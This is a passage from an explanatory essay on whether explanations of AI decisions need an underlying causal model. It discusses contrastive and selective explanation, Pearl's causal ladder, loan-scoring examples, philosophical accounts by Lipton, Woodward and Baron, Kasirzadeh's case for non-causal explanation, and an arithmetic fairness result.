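# Whether explanations of AI decisions need an underlying causal model

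## What it means for an explanation to need a causal model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do, such as why a program refused a loan or identified the bird in a photograph as a crow. This goal is older than machine learning. MYCIN, an early expert system that identified bacteria using hand-written rules, already let users ask "Why didn't you do X?", as the computer scientist Miller recalls in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). Systems that learn from data have no hand-written rules that could explain their decisions, but researchers have devised so many techniques for explaining these systems that the field now relies on surveys of surveys, as Karimi notes in *Position* (2026).

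When people explain events to each other, they usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, and they name only a few of the causes. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can explain an AI decision in that way without a causal model, which is roughly a written-out account of what depends on what. They also mean different things by "need" and have different models in mind.

### Contrast and selection

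Miller's survey of how people explain things, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the example of someone asking why Elizabeth opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed. It is a poor answer if the questioner wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. The opened door is the *fact*, the alternative the questioner has in mind is the *foil*, and a *contrastive explanation* cites what makes the difference between the two. Questioners often don't state the foil, so it is easy to give them a true answer that doesn't help them.

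The open door had many other causes. Nobody had locked it, Elizabeth could reach the handle, and a carpenter once hung it on hinges. People leave these out when they explain why the door is open. A *selective explanation* names a few causes chosen for their relevance to the listener. For someone who thought they had locked the door an hour ago, the relevant cause is that it was unlocked. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) make the same point about software in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. Explanation tools tend to pick out the features with the most statistical weight, but relevance also depends on what the listener cares about and expects.

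Asking why the fact occurred rather than the foil narrows the explanation somewhat, because it rules out any factor that would have led to both. But "what makes the difference" is causal language, and we need a few formal concepts to say exactly what the phrase commits a speaker to.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A *causal model* consists of variables plus equations that give each variable's dependence on others, so that one can compute the effects of changes. Many authors write "structural causal model" for the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill:

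- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The gas connection, the igniter and "meat on" are each 0 or 1. Four variables are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model. The equations determine the other three, which are endogenous. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

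The *intervention* gives these equations their causal content. It sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts the variable's usual dependence on its causes. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame burns low wherever the knob is set. To model this, we replace the equation for the flame with flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. Solving them again gives rare meat and a gas level that is still 3. The change affects the meat but not the gas, and this one-way behaviour separates a causal model from an ordinary set of equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* treats an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside, with no essential link to human action. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin flip can be the intervention. It decides who takes the drug, so schooling and health insurance,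 which would normally influence that, no longer do.

A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare." Many philosophers have tried to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. In the simplest version, saying that one event caused another means that the second would not have occurred without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out this version and then describes the doubts about it.

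Computing a counterfactual from a causal model takes three steps, which Karimi, following standard usage, calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a diner knows the grill's equations but sees only a well-done steak. *Abduction* means inferring the outside conditions from what happened. Here, the meat's value can be 3 only if the meat was on, the igniter was pressed, the gas was connected and the knob was at 3. *Action* means intervening, in this case by replacing the flame's equation with flame = 1. *Prediction* means solving the modified equations under the inferred conditions, which gives a rare steak. A diner who had a long record of past steaks but no equations could not carry out the abduction step.

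### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels by the kind of information needed to answer them. The examples here follow his 2018 paper, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

| Level | Activity | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | $P(y \mid x)$ | How likely is the disease, given this symptom? |
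| Intervention | Doing | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The expression $do(x)$ means that someone set X to the value x rather than just observed it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with the lights in a house. If I see them on, I infer that somebody is home, but if I switch them on myself, I make no such inference. The bottom row of the table is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′. Pearl's example is what Joe would earn had he finished college, given his actual salary and the two years he attended.

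The levels form a ladder, and answering a question on one level takes information from that level or a higher one. A shop's sales records show what customers bought at past prices, but they can't by themselves settle what customers would do if the shop doubled the price, because past price rises may have happened in different conditions. An experiment can settle that. But even an experiment can't show whether a particular patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later formalised this ordering in a theorem. According to the summary in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

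Pearl puts the question "Why?" on the top level. If he is right, explanation is the most demanding use of data. He also judged in 2018 that the learning machines of the day were stuck on the bottom level, but his ordering of the questions doesn't depend on that judgment.

### A refused loan, and three things to model

A bank gives each loan applicant a score, in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 120:

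$$\text{score} = \text{income} + 2 \times \text{savings}$$

An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 30 scores 110, and the bank refuses. Raising the income alone by 10, or the savings alone by 5, would bring the score to 120 and flip the decision. With the refusal as the fact and approval as the foil, there are therefore at least two correct contrastive explanations, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between these two.

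Each of them is an *input counterfactual*, a change to the system's inputs that would have changed its output, with the system held fixed. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn against confusing these with the counterfactuals people use to establish what causes what in general. With input counterfactuals, the program and its list of inputs limit the possible alternatives, and one can reliably compute what the output would be because the program stays the same.

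Such a computation uses a *model of the system*, a causal model of the AI itself, from its inputs through its internal steps to its output. For the bank, this model is one line of arithmetic and a threshold. For a neural network, in Karimi's account, the layers and outputs are the variables that the equations determine, and the particular input supplies the outside conditions. Developers have the full model, in the sense that they have every weight, but that doesn't give them an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell trained a deliberately small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even that network had 941 weights, too many to list as a useful explanation, so someone still has to select what to include.

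A *model of the world* is a causal model of the people and things that the inputs describe. It would include where savings come from, which the bank's formula does not. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) uses a similar loan in which savings equal three-tenths of income plus an initial deposit, so a raise changes both income and savings. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), the second input is spending, which may rise with income and offset part of the gain. Such links matter most for *recourse*, which is advice on what a person can do to get a different decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) gives examples where advice taken directly from input counterfactuals asks too much of the applicant or doesn't work.

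Beckers gives another example of how much the system and the world can differ. People with very large savings rent a safety-deposit box at the bank, and everyone with a box gets a loan. A program that learns to predict the bank's decisions might predict approval for anyone with a box. "It predicted approval because you have a box" is then a correct explanation of the program. But "rent a box and the bank will lend to you" is absurd advice, because the bank lends on the basis of wealth, and the box is only a sign of it. Both sentences mention the same feature, but you need a model of the world to see what is wrong with the advice.

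The literature's terms are easy to misread here. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) distinguishes "model-level" from "system-level" explanations, where "model" means the AI and "system" covers the causal links among the features in the world. Beckers likewise uses "target system" for the part of the world that the program is about.

Suppose the bank uses an agent to deal with its customers, a program that chooses one action after another: offer a loan now, wait six months, raise a credit limit. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. If a customer asks why it waited rather than making an offer, a decent answer would probably mention how an offer would have affected the customer's debts, and so the program's later options. That answer requires a *model of the environment*, a causal model of how an agent's actions change its surroundings. This overlaps with a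 model of the world, but its variables include the agent's own actions, which affect the situations it faces next. Pearl instead thought a causal model of the environment was essential for keeping a learned policy working when conditions change. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still describes his three levels as ways of reasoning about an environment.

### Two senses of "need"

The claim that explanations need a causal model may mean two things. The information claim is that an explanation must convey *causal information*, which is any truth about what made a difference to the outcome, wherever the speaker got it. The model claim is that a sound explanation is possible only if someone already has an explicit causal model, with its variables and equations.

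The information claim can be true while the model claim is false. A clerk at the bank who has never seen the scoring formula could re-enter the refused application with an income of 60 instead of 50, see it approved, and tell the applicant that another 10 of income would have been enough. This is causal information, because she intervened on the system and reported the result, even though she has no equations for it.

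A defender of the model claim could reply that the software is itself the model, since anyone with access can use it to compute what a changed input would do. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim rather trivial, because every program that runs would then have a causal model. The reply also covers only inputs and outputs, and doesn't explain the steps in between. Nor does it work for questions about the world outside the software. Nobody can re-run the applicant's last three years with a better salary to see what would have happened to the savings. Answering that question requires assumptions about how income affects savings, which makes the model claim look much stronger in such cases.

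*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) requires a causal model to generate explanations, but the person who receives an explanation needs to know less about that model's details. According to the same paper, having a causal model does not settle the explanation, because two causal models that both fit the data can produce opposite explanations of the same AI system, each presented as certain.

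Karimi takes the strongest position. He argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete answers to XAI questions, and offers theorems to support this. But he also calls the theorems a normative ideal, and allows that explanations based on correlation may be enough when the aim is only to spot patterns or biases. In an appendix, he writes that his main position is that "XAI questions are inherently causal", with structural causal models as one principled way of handling them. That position is much closer to the information claim than to the model claim, so it is easier to defend.

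Beckers thinks that whether an explanation needs a causal model of the world depends on its purpose. He considers measures of association appropriate for explaining what a program did, but thinks that guiding action also requires a causal model of the world. Karimi places questions about the program itself higher on Pearl's ladder, as questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Karimi seems right, at least about methods that work by altering inputs, because feeding a changed input to a fixed program is an intervention on that program, even if it reveals nothing about the world.

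Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reject the claim that explanations for everyday use need a causal model. They wanted to see how much they could do with minimal assumptions, and concluded that "detailed causal models are unnecessary for counterfactual explanations to be of use". One of their reasons is that applicants often want to check their file for mistakes, and a wrong income figure on a form does not change the savings figure next to it. Another is that it is hard to build an accurate model of how factors such as age, body mass and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then to explain it to a lay person. They grant that experts may need such a model, for instance doctors deciding which treatment will move a patient out of a risk group. Their view comes closest in this debate to the idea that contrast alone suffices, but it concerns only the model of the world, and their method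 still needs a program to query.

Miller's position is harder to place. He stresses that someone giving a contrastive explanation doesn't need to know all the causes of the fact, only those relevant to the foil. Yet the formal account in *Contrastive Explanation* assumes that the explainer already knows the causal graph, the diagram of which variables depend directly on which, and only needs to convey the relevant part to someone who doesn't.

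The information claim also has opponents. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a job applicant, Nora, whom an algorithm rejects, and argues that a full explanation of the rejection includes mathematical and statistical facts about how the algorithm works that are not causes of anything. The philosopher David Lewis had argued in *Causal Explanation* that explaining a particular event always means providing some information about its causal history. Nora's rejection is a particular event, so the two views conflict unless Kasirzadeh's mathematical facts turn out to be information about the rejection's causal history.

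## What contrastive and selective explanations take for granted

AI researchers took the ideas of contrast and selection largely from Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and identified four findings that he thought most people in AI had missed. Besides contrast and selection, he found that explanation is social, in that people explain things as part of a conversation and fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes. He also found that probabilities don't satisfy people well as explanations unless they come with a cause.

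Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. It doesn't help her if the teacher replies that most students got about 50%. It would be better to add why most students did badly, and better still to explain what went wrong in her own paper. Miller borrows another example, about a bag that holds only red balls. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a bad answer to "Why is this ball red?", since the ball is red because somebody painted it. But it is a good answer to "Why did a red ball come out of the bag?", because filling a bag with only red balls causes people to draw red ones. So a statistic explains an outcome only if it describes a cause of that outcome. By that standard, "most applicants like you get refused" does little to explain why a bank's program refused a particular loan applicant. It could still help explain how the program came to be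 so strict, if its developers trained it on those refusals.

### Where the foil came from

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued for contrast in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed rather than leading an honest life. A year earlier, Bas van Fraassen had asked why Adam ate the apple, a question that depends on its foil, like the one about Elizabeth's door. Gijsbers retells both stories in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (2018). Garfinkel and van Fraassen concluded that a plain "why P?" is ambiguous until somebody supplies the alternatives, which van Fraassen called the contrast class.

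These stories show that a foil settles what someone is asking, but not that the answer has to cite a cause. Lewis gave a causal account of the answer, on which it describes how the actual causal history differs from the one the alternative would have had. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked going to places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would have been a reason to visit any of the four.

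It follows that nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, because the two histories are the same up to the outcome. We can still say what led to the event. Language models often pick each word by a weighted lottery, but contrastive explanations of their choices can still be possible, because computers normally run such lotteries on numbers that they calculate from a stored starting value. We could then cite a difference in starting value, though it would not be a very interesting difference.

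### Hesslow's conditions and a burning barn

Miller credits Germund Hesslow with the first crisp definition of contrastive explanation, which rests on two conditions. First, we explain why objects differ in some property, not why one object has it. Second, explanatory relevance determines which causes we select and how much weight we give them. An explanation therefore involves an object, a *reference class* of other objects to compare it with, and a property that the object has and the others lack.

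Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, discusses a well-known example of a fire from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. People would explain the fire by the lit cigarette someone dropped and not mention the oxygen in the air, though the fire may have needed both equally. Suppose the fire burned down a barn. The object is this barn, the reference class is the other barns in the district, and the property is having burned. Every barn has oxygen in it, so oxygen can't account for the difference, but only this one had a lit cigarette in the hay.

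The explanation changes with the reference class. A sealed apple store stands near the barn, and its owner has removed nearly all the oxygen to keep the fruit fresh. Someone dropped a cigarette there too, and it went out. If we ask why the barn burned and the apple store didn't, the explanation is the oxygen rather than the cigarette, though the causes of the fire haven't changed.

Hesslow's conditions explain this switch well. But suppose the barn was also the only one in the district with a green door. The door distinguishes it from the other barns just as well as the cigarette does. We ignore the door because we know that green paint doesn't start fires, which we can't learn just by comparing barns. The second condition is about selecting causes, so someone must already know which of the differences are causes.

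The same problem comes up with software. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by five features, and follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in saying that "it has six legs" can explain why the program labelled something a beetle rather than a spider, without any mention of eyes or wings. But in Miller's table, beetles and spiders differ in four of the five features. If the program relies on wings and ignores legs, the answer about legs is wrong, even though legs are a real difference between fact and foil. Explaining why the program chose beetle rather than fly is easier, because in the table the two differ only in their number of eyes. If the program tells them apart by these features at all, it must be using the eyes.

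### Lipton's Difference Condition

We can compare the beetle and the fly using the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described as a way of finding causes. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, we may infer that it is a cause. Lipton noticed in *Making a Difference* that contrastive explanation has much the same structure. His Difference Condition says that a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P that had no "corresponding event" in the case where Q failed to happen.

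Lipton's standard example is paresis, a disease that develops from untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. If both had syphilis, it doesn't explain the difference, though it is still a cause of Smith's paresis. The foil can also change which cause we cite. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India had one and other countries didn't.

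*In Memoriam Peter Lipton* records that Lipton agreed with Garfinkel, van Fraassen and Lewis that contrasts help to pick out the explanatory part of an event's history. But he thought Lewis's test was wrong. Lewis's rule is to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Suppose that Monash and Oxford had both invited Lipton, and he chose Monash. The Monash invitation passes Lewis's test, because it led him to Monash and would not have led him to Oxford, but it clearly doesn't explain why he chose Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton's condition requires a difference between two things that really happened, instead of comparing the actual history with an imagined one. The Monash invitation fails this condition because Oxford invited him too.

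Lipton admitted that he had no general definition of a "corresponding" event and no settled view on what to do when several differences have opposing effects. He was also unsure about cases where there is nothing actual to compare with. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is only one thermometer, and it was in only one state at that moment.

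Many questions about AI decisions are like the thermometer question in that they concern a single case. An applicant asks why the bank refused an application rather than approving it. Lipton thought that a second case, such as Jones, stands in for an experiment we can't run, which would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. With software, we can come close to that experiment by changing something in the application and running it again. Input counterfactuals therefore fill a gap in Lipton's account fairly well.

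But they also run into a problem Lipton describes. Answering "What would have been different if the bank had approved the loan?" means reasoning back from a later outcome to earlier conditions, and such questions usually have too many answers. For the applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 30, the income might have been 60, or the savings 35. Lipton thought a well-chosen foil helps because it fixes part of the background. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and approved a neighbour with savings of 30 and an income of 60, the answer has to be income because their savings are the same. The comparison also rules out everything else the two have in common, "even though we do not know what all the similarities are". This is the best reason in Lipton's work to think someone can explain a contrast without anything like a full causal model.

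### How people choose among causes

Several causes often remain after the foil has ruled out others, but people still name only one or two. They tend to pick abnormal causes. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "faulty seals" was a better explanation than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", because there is oxygen around every launch and most shuttles don't have faulty seals. The listener's knowledge also matters. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* notes that people prefer the seals, which were only a likely cause, to the oxygen, which was a certain one, because everyone already knows about the oxygen. People also favour deliberate acts. If a man dies from poison in his dinner, the poison explains his death, but if we learn that someone put it there to kill him, that act becomes the explanation.

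Lewis dismissed such preferences as "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about the principles behind them. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, argues that they are more orderly. In one of his examples, a secretary keeps pens that staff may take but faculty may not. A staff member and a faculty member each take one, leaving the secretary without a pen to write down an important message. People rate the faculty member's action as more of a cause, though the shortage would not have happened without both. When either factor would have been enough alone, the preference reverses and people favour the more normal one.

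Because of this reversal, an explainer that selects causes as people do must know whether the factors combine by "and" or by "or". Suppose a bank's program refuses an applicant who has a short credit history, which is common, and a past bankruptcy, which is rare. If the program refuses only people with both, we would expect people to cite the bankruptcy. If either is enough for a refusal, we would expect them to cite the short history. The explainer therefore needs a small piece of a causal model, consisting of two causes, an outcome and the equation that connects them. Selection by foil can require less, since the explainer needs to know only what differs between the actual case and the foil.

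Woodward discusses several purposes that selection might serve, including telling people which factor would be best to intervene on. If selection does serve that purpose, it should be useful for recourse, although he also finds that people sometimes select causes in ways that don't serve it.

### Does the explainer have to know the causes already?

Woodward points out that discussions of selection start from a set of factors that everyone accepts as causally relevant, and that selection would make little sense without one. This supports the first step of a tempting argument for the model claim: selection picks from among the causes, so the explainer must already know them, and so must have a causal model.

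The second step is much weaker, because people can know that something was a cause without knowing much else. Lipton (1990), in an earlier paper also called *Contrastive Explanation*, observes that we can know the cause of an event without knowing what caused that cause or any law that connects the cause to the event. Miller similarly notes that although a bouncing ball's causal history goes back to the Big Bang, most adults can explain to a child why the ball stops.

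Lewis requires even less of an explanation. He counts almost any truth about an event's causal history as explanatory information, including the fact that something played no part in it. His weakest example is a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. Lewis thinks even this is informative, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. This generous standard makes the information claim more plausible but less useful as a test of explanations, since an AI company could meet it with as little information as the doctor gives.

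Miller separates finding causes from then selecting among them, and thinks AI research has concentrated on finding them. He describes this as often the easier job, because the causes inside a program are "well understood, formalised, and accessible". He even suggests that a program can explain its own decision without inferring the causes, because they are already known with certainty. This is reasonable for a planner with explicit rules, but it describes neural networks poorly. For a neural network, finding the causes is the hard part, because its developers can read every weight and still not know which features of the input made the difference.

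Knowing all the causes isn't enough either. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full account of the laws and conditions that produce it. Most of those conditions also keep the engine running, so removing one might just leave him with a car that doesn't start. He would learn more from knowing why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

### Temple's and Ruben's objections

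Dennis Temple objected that "P rather than Q" just means "P and not Q", so to explain it we must explain both why P happened and why Q didn't. If he is right, a contrastive explanation is at least as demanding as an ordinary one, and Lipton was wrong to hope that we could explain a difference without explaining the whole event.

Lipton replied that the reading gives the wrong results. When P and Q can't both happen, "P and not Q" adds nothing to P, so on this reading whatever explains P should explain it against every such foil. But a race's high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, who runs badly at altitude, without explaining why he beat Williams, who like Johnson is an altitude specialist. When P and Q can both happen, as with paresis in Smith and in Jones, explaining why Smith fell ill doesn't explain why Jones stayed well.

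Gijsbers discusses another of Lipton's examples, in which Lipton went to see *Jumpers*, a modern play, when *Candide* was also on. His taste for modern plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. So the contrast is easier to explain than the bare fact, and Temple's reading doesn't allow this. John Carroll, who shares that reading, answered that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, and imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand. "Putting it in a fire would hurt more" may explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but nobody would accept it as the reason he is stabbing himself.

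David-Hillel Ruben also doubted that contrast adds anything special. He proposed that "P rather than Q" means that P happened and that this "eclipsed" Q, or roughly, prevented it. Each half then gets an ordinary explanation. This suits a single loan decision, since refusing an application rules out approving it. It works badly for comparisons between people. Smith's illness didn't protect Jones, as Lipton said, and a bank normally doesn't approve one applicant because it refused her neighbour. Ruben later allowed other connections between P and Q besides prevention.

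The most promising defence of the ordinary kind of explanation comes from Christopher Hitchcock, who proposes that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two happened. Given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his taste in drama is enough to explain which one. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, thinks this proposal does better than Temple's or Ruben's, but points out that believers in contrast could accept it too, because the assumption serves the same purpose as the foil. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a complete explanation that nobody could ever give, and that the two camps no longer disagree about anything substantial.

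Which side is right matters little for the question of causal models, as long as Temple's version is wrong. Both Lipton's account and Hitchcock's let people explain a contrast by giving only part of the causal history.

### Baron on understanding a decision

The philosopher Sam Baron argued in 2023 that explanations of AI decisions should produce understanding, not just satisfy people. He says philosophers generally accept that someone understands why an event happened only if they correctly believe that some particular thing caused it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had listed helping people understand a decision as the first aim of explaining it. A successful explanation therefore has to give people true information about causes. Baron means causes of the program's output, and sets aside how income and savings affect each other in the world.

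Baron distinguishes the feeling of understanding from genuine understanding, which requires true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw correct conclusions from them. People may like an explanation because it is familiar or gives them a clear plan, and still come away with false beliefs about why the program did what it did. This is a convincing reply to the view that an explanation has done its job if the listener is happy with it, for decisions such as loans, where an applicant may want to challenge the outcome and a comforting falsehood would not help her.

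Baron then asks whether input counterfactuals supply true causal information. Not every true counterfactual does. For example, if you hadn't written an "a", you wouldn't have written the word "party", but writing the letter doesn't cause you to write the word. He therefore uses a definition from Woodward's earlier work. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability while we hold the other variables fixed.

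Input counterfactuals pass this test. If changing income alone flips the decision, income is a cause of the decision. If the decision flips only when income and marital status change together, Baron treats the pair as a single variable and each member as part of a cause. Such a group must include only variables that contribute to the flip. Otherwise, an address that the program ignores could count as part of a cause just because it changed along with income.

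Input counterfactuals can't guarantee a complete list of causes. The usual methods look for the smallest change that flips the output, so they can miss an input that matters only when it changes a lot. Baron imagines a bank that wants to hide its program's use of race. The bank measures changes so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change in income, savings or debt. The search then never reports race, although everything it does report is true. An applicant who suspects discrimination wouldn't learn that race was a cause of the decision.

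Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical changes they could make. The complete list of causes may take a great deal of computation to produce. A program with 20 inputs has 1,048,575 groups of inputs to test, and each group can take many combinations of values. Baron grants that nobody has yet shown this to be feasible.

Baron's argument supports the information claim if one accepts his condition on understanding, which philosophers who believe in non-causal explanations of AI decisions may not accept. It gives the model claim less support, because the test requires a list of variables and the freedom to change them, and one can apply it before writing down any equations. But Baron also expects people who understand a decision to be able to draw conclusions about similar cases, and single counterfactuals help little with that. The clerk who found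 that another 10 of income would have been enough can't tell the next customer whether another 5 of savings would be. She has to run the program again, while someone who knows the scoring formula can answer at once.

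## Arguments that some explanations of AI decisions are not causal

Baron assumes that understanding an event requires knowing at least one of its causes. Some philosophers of science reject this, and Kasirzadeh applies their view to AI. She objects that Miller acknowledges non-causal definitions of explanation but declares them "out of scope" for his survey. She finds the same restriction in work by Mittelstadt and colleagues, and argues that it leaves out facts people need to judge whether an algorithm should make such decisions at all.

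### Five questions about Nora

Nora is the job applicant whom an algorithm rejected. Kasirzadeh imagines that the algorithm is a deep neural network, and splits "Why was Nora rejected?" into five questions:

1. Which of Nora's input features caused the rejection?
2. Which of them correlated with it?
3. Which statistical assumptions, and which function that the training optimised, helped to determine it?
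4. What part did the training data play?
5. Which measurable features represented Nora?

Most XAI tools address only the first two. They might list Nora's ethnicity as a reason, or show that Aron, who had a very similar CV but had stayed longer in his previous job, was successful. Such answers don't explain why the program works as it does. Perhaps the company defined a good employee as one who stays a long time, because replacing people is expensive. Somebody also decided to represent Nora with a few numbers, so a quality that nobody can measure, like dignity, could not count in her favour.

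The training itself adjusted the network's weights to minimise a *loss function*, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. A common one is the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\hat{f}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for the $i$-th of $n$ past applicants and $\hat{f}(x_i)$ is the network's prediction. Kasirzadeh holds that facts about mathematical structure, statistics and optimisation partly explain the rejection and are not causal. She wants explanations of high-stakes decisions to include these facts even if most people can't follow them, because a company that gives only simple explanations may be hiding the main reason for a decision.

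### Strawberries and bridges

Her philosophical background includes Marc Lange's book *Because Without Cause* (2016) and *Explanation Beyond Causation* (2018), a collection edited by Alexander Reutlinger and Juha Saatsi. A standard example in this literature is a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Lange thinks explanations like this work by showing that the outcome had to happen, in a stronger sense than any causal law can supply.

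*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) discusses a richer example, the bridges of Königsberg. The town had four areas of land and seven bridges, and nobody could find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Euler proved that there was none. A walker passing through an area arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so an area must have an even number of bridges unless the walk starts or ends there. At most two areas can therefore have an odd number, but all four areas in Königsberg did. One had five bridges and the others had three each.

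A defender of causal explanation can reply that people could have changed the number of strawberries and the layout of the bridges. With 24 strawberries, each child would have got eight. If the town had demolished any one of its bridges, only two odd areas would have remained and the walk would have been possible. By Woodward's test, the layout of the bridges is therefore a cause of every walker's failure. Euler's theorem describes how the failure depends on the layout, much as an equation in a causal model would. Kasirzadeh seems to go too far in writing that the mathematical fact, "not any causal relation", is responsible for the mother's failure, because the fact about 23 wouldn't matter if she had 24 strawberries.

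Still, the theorem is not a cause, since nobody could intervene to make it false. Without it, we would know that walkers kept failing but not that they had to fail. These examples show that much of an explanation's power can come from something non-causal, but not that an explanation can do without causal information altogether.

### What training causes

Kasirzadeh argues that the loss function helps explain Nora's rejection because a different loss function could have led to a different output. But this makes the loss function a cause by Woodward's definition. The developers could change only the loss function, retrain the network and see what happens to Nora's application. They could do the same with the training data or the list of features. These choices shape the weights, and the weights together with Nora's application produce the rejection. So her questions about the loss function,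 the data and the features are also about causes, ones that come earlier than the inputs.

One of her examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed all 189 people on board. The plane's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when the sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down. She uses the crash to argue that explanations of algorithmic outputs must include mathematical information, but "the software relied on one bad sensor" is an ordinary causal explanation.

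This reply does not answer her complaint about XAI tools, because input counterfactuals hold the program fixed and so can never show that the company chose to predict how long people stay. If that choice mattered most, Nora needs causal information that goes back to the program's training.

Some of the facts on her list can't be causes. *Backpropagation*, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight, uses the chain rule from calculus, and insurers use the law of large numbers to set prices. But the chain rule held for Aron as well as Nora, so it can't explain why the company hired him rather than her. Theorems like these explain more general things, such as why training reduces error or why an insurer with more customers is less likely to run out of money.

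Optimality is better at explaining why one outcome occurred rather than another. Kasirzadeh mentions software that draws up nurses' schedules by linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. If one schedule is cheaper than all the others that satisfy the hospital's rules, every correct solver will find it. We can then explain why the nurses got this schedule rather than another by comparing the costs, without describing the solver's steps. This works less well for neural networks. Many sets of weights may fit the training data about equally well, and the set that training ends with depends partly on random starting values, so the fact that the weights minimise the loss doesn't settle what happens to Nora.

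A better example comes from research on fairness. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that some unfair treatment is mathematically unavoidable, and cite Alexandra Chouldechova's work from 2017. Suppose a bank's program flags likely defaulters in two groups of 100 borrowers. In group A 50 people will default, and in group B 20 will. In both groups the program catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags do default. In group A it catches 40 defaulters and flags 50 people, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers, or 20%. In group B it catches 16 and flags 20, so it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 reliable borrowers, or 5%. In general,

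$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times c$$

where $p$ is the share of the group who default, $v$ the share of flagged people who default, and $c$ the share of defaulters whom the program catches. If $v$ and $c$ are the same in both groups and $p$ is not, the false alarm rates have to differ.

This explains why reliable borrowers in group A face more false alarms than those in group B, and no description of the training would explain it better. Retraining can't remove the gap unless the developers give up one of the two 80% figures. The difference in default rates has real-world causes, but the step from that difference to the gap is purely arithmetic. The explanation applies only to groups, so it doesn't explain why the program flagged a particular reliable borrower.

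### Are trained networks mathematical objects?

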